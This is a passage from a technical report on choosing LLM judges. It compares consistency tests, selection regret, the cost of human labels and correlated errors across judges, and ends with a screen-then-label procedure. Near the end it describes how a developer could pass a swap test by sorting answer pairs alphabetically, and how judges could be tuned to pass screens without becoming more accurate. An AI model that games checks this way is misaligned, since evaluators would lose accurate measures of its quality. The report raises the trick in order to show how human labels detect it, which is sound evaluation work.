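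TrustJudge treats single scores in a similar way. If a judge gives 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4, it would normally report 3, but TrustJudge uses the average, 3.38. The average keeps detail that rounding discards, though that detail still comes from the judge. Using averages on a finer scale cut conflicts between Llama-3.1-70B's scores and its pairwise verdicts from 23.32% to 14.89%. The new scores were closer to the reference than the old ones in 54.5% of cases on a 100-point scale and 51.8% on a 5-point scale; 50% would mean no improvement.

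A prompt can improve one kind of consistency and damage another. Xu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first reduced position bias but produced more non-transitive preferences. Allowing ties made both problems worse. A checklist of criteria reduced non-transitivity only slightly.

### Noise, bias and new information

Averaging over orders, breaking ties and running tournaments reduce noise or position bias in the preferences a judge already has. They improve agreement with people only if those preferences match human ones more often than not. If a judge consistently prefers something that people don't, improving agreement requires information about what people prefer.

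Liu and colleagues' experiment contains both kinds of change. Rearranging the formula gives u = 0.5 + (change in agreement ÷ change in commutativity), where u is how accurate the judge would have to be on the newly stable pairs to produce the change in agreement if steadier verdicts were the only change. The table shows this new calculation for both versions of the experiment, on the assumption that agreement covers both orders.

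| Step | Change in commutativity | Change in agreement | Accuracy needed on newly stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training to noisy human labels, first version | +18.2 | +6.0 | 83% |
| No training to noisy human labels, second version | +11.4 | +8.4 | 124% |
| Noisy to repaired labels, first version | +2.8 | −0.2 | 43% |
| Noisy to repaired labels, second version | +9.3 | −2.2 | 26% |

An accuracy of 124% is impossible, and 83% is implausible, because the untrained model was right on only about 70% of the pairs that were already stable. Training on the human labels must therefore have changed the model's preferences as well as their stability, even with one label in ten flipped. Repairing those labels made the verdicts more stable still, but there was no sign that the additional stable verdicts were better than guesses. All four estimates are rough because the test set was small.

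Xu and colleagues also corrected their rankings for length, to remove the advantage that the judge gives to longer answers. Consistency tests can miss this preference. Adding the correction while keeping the fixed baseline raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0%, while using the tournament without the correction raised it to 85.4%. Correcting a known difference between the judge's preferences and the target ranking therefore produced more than three times the gain of a better tournament, although some of that gain comes from using an Arena ranking that was itself adjusted for style.

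*DIAL* (2026) estimates order effects separately from human preferences. It estimates the order effects without human labels, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the combined verdicts of several judges.

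## Can consistency replace human labels when choosing a judge?

Consistency can replace human labels only if the most consistent judge is also the best one, or close to it. A correlation across many judges doesn't settle this, because someone choosing a judge will use only one of them. Selection regret measures what the choice costs:

selection regret = human agreement of the best judge available − human agreement of the judge chosen

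### Choosing one of ten judges

Liu and colleagues tested ten models on three datasets with two kinds of prompt, so a rule for choosing a judge can be tested in six settings. The regrets below, in percentage points, were calculated for this report from their main results table. The last column shows the average regret from choosing a judge at random.

| Dataset and prompting | Most commutative | Most transitive | Always Deepseek-chat | Random choice |
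|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, direct | 0 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| NovelEval, direct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| CaTeRS, direct | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 5.1 |
| SummEval, chain-of-thought | 0 | 5.8 | 0 | 9.4 |
| NovelEval, chain-of-thought | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| CaTeRS, chain-of-thought | 0 | 5.6 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Average | 0.3 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 6.3 |

Choosing a judge by commutativity gives the best one five times out of six. Choosing by transitivity is barely better than choosing at random, and on CaTeRS with direct prompting it leads to Phi-3-mini, the worst of the ten judges.

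But commutativity hardly improves on always choosing Deepseek-chat, which was a large, recent model when Liu and colleagues ran their study. That rule uses no consistency test and never loses more than 1.6 points. The most commutative judge is Deepseek-chat in every case but one. Negation invariance had the weakest correlation with agreement on SummEval and NovelEval, yet it has the same low regret as always choosing Deepseek-chat because it picks that model all six times, so a test can do well here just by favouring one strong model.

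Choosing a judge is harder without Deepseek-chat among the candidates. Picking the most commutative of the other nine loses 4.0 points on average, compared with 6.1 for a random choice. On CaTeRS with chain-of-thought prompting, this rule loses 13.4 points because it selects Phi-3-medium, which agrees least with the labels. Always choosing Gemma-2-9B would lose only 1.0 point on average, but preferring it to the larger Phi-3-medium requires some hindsight. Always choosing Phi-3-medium would lose 4.9.

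### Choosing one of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues' judges are newer and come from more companies. The next table, also a new calculation, applies five rules to them. Ranks are out of all 21 judges, although only 17 have a flip rate and a test-retest score. Regret is measured in Cohen's kappa.

| Rule | Judge chosen | MT-Bench rank (regret) | JudgeBench rank (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest position bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 (0.064) | 10 (0.272) |
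| Highest test-retest reliability | Qwen 3 8B | 18 (0.105) | 19 (0.586) |
| Lowest flip rate | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 (0) | 2 (0.034) |
| Highest price | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.022) | 1 (0) |
| Latest release | MiniMax M2.7 | 17 (0.081) | 5 (0.160) |

How well consistency works for choosing a judge depends heavily on how it is measured. The most repeatable judge is one of the worst at agreeing with human annotators, and the judge with the least position bias is average. Choosing the judge with the lowest flip rate gives an excellent one, but so does choosing the most expensive judge.

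Flip rate is also less useful without the three leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among the 14 remaining judges with known flip rates, GPT-oss 120B has the lowest flip rate on MT-Bench but ranks seventh, and GPT-5.4 has the lowest on JudgeBench but ranks sixth. In Han and Kim's comparison with Chatbot Arena votes, choosing the judge least affected by order would have lowered kappa by 0.10.

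### What human labels cost

Feng and colleagues' figure of about $82,000 for people to repeat a $7 SAGE run assumes 1,911 tokens of text per comparison at $0.0022 per token:

1,911 × $0.0022 = $4.20 per judgment

$4.20 × 19,500 judgments ≈ $82,000

Their estimate of 100 days likewise assumes that someone reads 260 tokens a minute around the clock.

Nobody needs 19,500 human judgments to choose between two judges. Suppose both judges evaluate the same pairs of answers and people label each pair once. Score a pair +1 if only the first judge matches the label, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap in human agreement between the two judges. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of the n pairs, and the gap is small, then:

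95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(d ÷ n)

If d is 0.25, 400 pairs give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400), or 4.9 percentage points. Labelling them at $4.20 each costs about $1,700, roughly a fiftieth of SAGE's estimated cost of human annotation.

Labelling only the pairs on which the two judges differ can cut the cost further. When the judges give the same verdict on a pair, both match the human label or both miss it, so labelling that pair can't change the gap. If they differ on 100 of the 400 pairs, the labels cost about $420 and give the same margin. Feng and colleagues' annotators took 10.4 minutes over each hard pair, and at that rate 100 pairs would take about 17 hours.

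Even a small sample limits the expected loss from choosing the wrong judge. With 400 pairs, the standard error of the gap between two judges is 2.5 points. If one judge is actually 1.9 points better, random error will put the other ahead about 23% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.4 points. No other true gap gives a larger expected loss, because a wrong choice matters less when the gap is smaller and is less likely when it is larger.

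| Pairs judged | Labels on all pairs | Labels on disagreements only | Margin of error | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $420 | $105 | 9.8 points | 0.85 points |
| 400 | $1,682 | $420 | 4.9 points | 0.42 points |
| 1,000 | $4,204 | $1,051 | 3.1 points | 0.27 points |

These new calculations apply to two judges whose verdicts differ on a quarter of pairs. They also assume accurate labels; wrong labels would shrink the measured gap between the judges. Comparing more judges raises the chance that a weaker one scores highest by luck.

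Choosing which pairs to label can save money too. *Metric Match* (2026) uses verdicts from several models to pick a representative subset for people to label. This reduced the error in estimates of a judge's reliability by 18.7% on average, compared with random selection. If error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about 264 labels chosen this way would give estimates as accurate as 400 random ones. The method estimates how reliable a judge is but doesn't address how to choose the best one.

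Consistency tests can also cost more than $7. That price assumes a model priced at about $0.15 per million input tokens. At Claude Opus 4.6's $5 per million, the input for a full SAGE run would cost about $186, and running 20 judges at that price would cost more than labelling 400 pairs. A swap test on 400 pairs is much smaller, and its input would cost less than $8 per judge.

### Stable ratings can still be wrong

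Feng and colleagues also suggest using SAGE to choose judges for automatic leaderboards. They compared SAGE scores with the width of the confidence intervals around models' ratings on Arena-Hard-Auto, which ranks chatbots with an LLM judge. Less consistent models had wider intervals, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64 for pair instability and 0.60 for the number of changes needed to form a ranking. If this test used the study's thirteen main judges, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.64 correlation is about 0.13 to 0.88.

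A narrow interval means that a rating would change little if the leaderboard used a different sample of questions. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, a chatbot that always writes more than its rivals would get the same rating from any sample, whatever people think of its answers. A judge that often changes its verdict adds noise to the ratings, so some correlation is expected even if more consistent judges have preferences no closer to human ones.

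The paper also treats the interval around a model's rating as a sign of how stable that model is as a judge. But leaderboards normally rate the chatbots being evaluated, so it is unclear whether the intervals describe the judges' stability or the chatbots'.

### Statistics that describe the test items

Some label-free statistics depend so heavily on the test items that they provide little information about the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three that come from exam research. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which measures whether the items on a test rank students consistently. When an LLM judge marks answers against a checklist, the answers correspond to students and the checklist items to exam questions.

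Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with its own ten-item checklist. Every answer contained a random subset of the ten points, so the correct marks were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable. It was wrong on 4.72% of items, nearly always by giving credit for a point that was missing. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

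A perfect judge would therefore also have appeared to have a reliability of only 0.52. A closely related formula shows why:

reliability = K × r ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × r]

K is the number of checklist items and r is the average correlation between them. With ten items and a correlation of 0.098, the result is 0.52. The value is low because whether an answer includes one point does little to predict whether it includes another.

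Zhu then simulated judges with the same 4.72% error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with twice the error rate of another could get almost the same coefficient (0.457 against 0.451) if the answers it judged varied more in quality.

The other two statistics are meant for pass-or-fail decisions and had a similar problem. The dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 for the correct marks, depending on the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how often a pass or fail matches the result from a much longer checklist, was 0.75 to 0.85 for the correct marks. Neither statistic estimates how often the judge makes the right decision, which Haiku did 90% to 96% of the time.

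Zhu makes the same objection to the marginal reliability of 0.7 that Choi and colleagues require before accepting a judge. Marginal reliability depends partly on how much the texts differ in quality, so a good judge could fall short of 0.7 on a set of similar texts.

Commutativity is less vulnerable to this problem. An error-free judge would score 100% on any set of pairs with a clear winner. The test changes the order of the answers and measures how the judge responds to that change. The score still depends on how close the answers are, so all candidate judges should be tested on the same pairs. To show whether a judge is right, Zhu recommends reporting the rates at which it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects items. Measuring these rates requires correct labels.

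### Agreement among judges

Someone without human labels might choose the judge that agrees most with other judges. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose judges X and Y are wrong on the same 20% of pairs, while judge Z is wrong on 15%, independently of the other two. X and Y agree with each other every time, but each agrees with Z only 71% of the time. This method would therefore choose X or Y, even though Z is the most accurate.

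Real judges share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges made from five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. They convert such a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

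These ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, calculated as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

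More capable judges can share more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. On 400 RewardBench pairs, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset focused on safety, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

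With those PKU-SafeRLHF figures, two of the judges would agree on about 84% of pairs. Someone who assumed that the judges were equally accurate and made independent errors would infer that each was about 91% accurate. The equal-accuracy assumption makes this estimate approximate, but it shows how far agreement can overstate accuracy.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, use agreement between judges more cautiously, to decide which judges are worth an expert's time. They wanted a judge that could run on a university's own hardware and score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. A local judge passed on a metric if its scores matched those of two commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges' scores matched each other. Two of the three local judges passed on at least four of the seven metrics, the minimum required.

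The rule accepts a judge when the data show no clear difference, so a judge can pass more easily when the data are noisy. The two commercial judges weren't necessarily right either. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, often flagged facts as invented when no other judge did. Without expert grades, nobody can tell whether it flagged too many or the other judges missed real errors. DeShong and colleagues accept this limit and plan an expert review as the final stage.

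### Can the judge answer the question itself?

A judge that can't solve a problem may struggle to recognise a correct solution. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered them, and human experts marked all 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges.

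Judges agreed well with the experts mainly on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. In one analysis, limited to questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges without a reference answer agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.56 on questions they had got right and 0.22 on those they had got wrong. Giving the judges an expert's reference answer raised kappa to 0.74 and 0.57, respectively.

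A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for an expert's. GPT-4o's kappa in pairwise grading fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it relied on its own answers to questions it had got wrong. The small Qwen2.5-7B could outperform GPT-4o when only Qwen had expert references. On tasks with right answers, paying experts to write references may help more than finding a better judge. Each finance question and its reference took about an hour to write and check, but a judge can use one reference to grade any number of answers.

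Another danger is that the judge and the model it evaluates make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same one. In the paper's tests on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

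A judge's ability to answer the questions itself is more closely tied to accuracy than the other signals, because it tests the knowledge the judge needs. But measuring it requires an answer key, which is a form of labeling. If the target questions have no key, an existing exam on the same subject can help. Neither a key nor an exam helps much when people are choosing between two poems or two polite emails. Swap tests work on any pairwise task, and agreement among judges works on any task, but a judge can still score well by repeating its own mistakes or sharing those of other judges.

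### Screening first, then labelling

Commutativity is more useful for ruling out weak judges than for picking the best one. In Liu and colleagues' data, dropping the five least commutative of the ten judges would have kept the best judge in all six cases and all of the top three in five. The exception was CaTeRS with chain-of-thought prompting, where it would have removed Llama-3-8B, the second-best judge.

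The result is even clearer for the 17 judges with flip rates in Norman and colleagues' study. On JudgeBench, the nine judges with the lowest flip rates also have the nine highest kappas. On MT-Bench, the nine with the lowest flip rates include the top six by kappa. But in Han and Kim's smaller study, the judge closest to voters ranked third of five for order consistency, so a strict consistency screen would have removed it.

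This evidence supports a generous screen followed by labels:

1. **Collect a few hundred pairs from the target task.** They should include answers from the systems that the judge will compare, because a judge can be too kind to one model and too harsh to another.
2. **Run every candidate on every pair in both orders.** Use the same prompt and settings that the judge will have in practice. Check for missing or unusable verdicts, then drop roughly the least commutative half.
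3. **Have people label the pairs on which the remaining judges differ.** Choose the judge that matches more labels. If the gap is within the margin of error, choose the cheaper one.
4. **Label a random sample of the other pairs.** Labels on disagreements reveal which judge is better, but not whether either is good enough.

The cut-off in the second step is based on past results. Using the ceiling of (1 + c)/2 on human agreement, where c is commutativity, would rule out almost no judges. Gemma-2-9B agreed with people on 73.8% of SummEval pairs, so only judges with a commutativity below 47.6% would certainly do worse. None of the ten judges had a commutativity that low.

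In the third step, each pair should count as one observation, even though the judge sees it twice. Treating related verdicts as independent can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers on samples of 100 pairs, using votes from ten judges. In up to 28% of samples, the difference was statistically significant when every vote counted separately but not when each pair counted once.

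The screen will become less useful if developers start tuning judges to pass it. They already have ways to raise consistency. In Feng and colleagues' tests, five of six judges fine-tuned for evaluation changed their verdicts less often on hard answers than the models they were built from. Having a judge write its own marking criteria before comparing answers cut instability by 16.1%. These changes might also make a judge more accurate, but a swap test can't measure accuracy.

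A developer could even pass the test without changing the model, by sorting each pair of answers alphabetically before the judge sees them. The judge would then get the same prompt whichever answer the user put first, so its commutativity would be 100% apart from random variation. Suppose that before sorting, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 60% of pairs and agreed with human annotators on 80% of those. On the other 40%, it agreed with them in only one of the two orders, so its overall agreement rate was 68%. Sorting makes its verdicts on those pairs consistent, but only about half of them will match the annotators' choices, so the agreement rate stays at about 68%.

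Human labels make this trick detectable, because the judge's accuracy on stable pairs falls from 80% to 68%. The labelled pairs should stay private, and the procedure should be repeated whenever the judge is retrained or given a new prompt.
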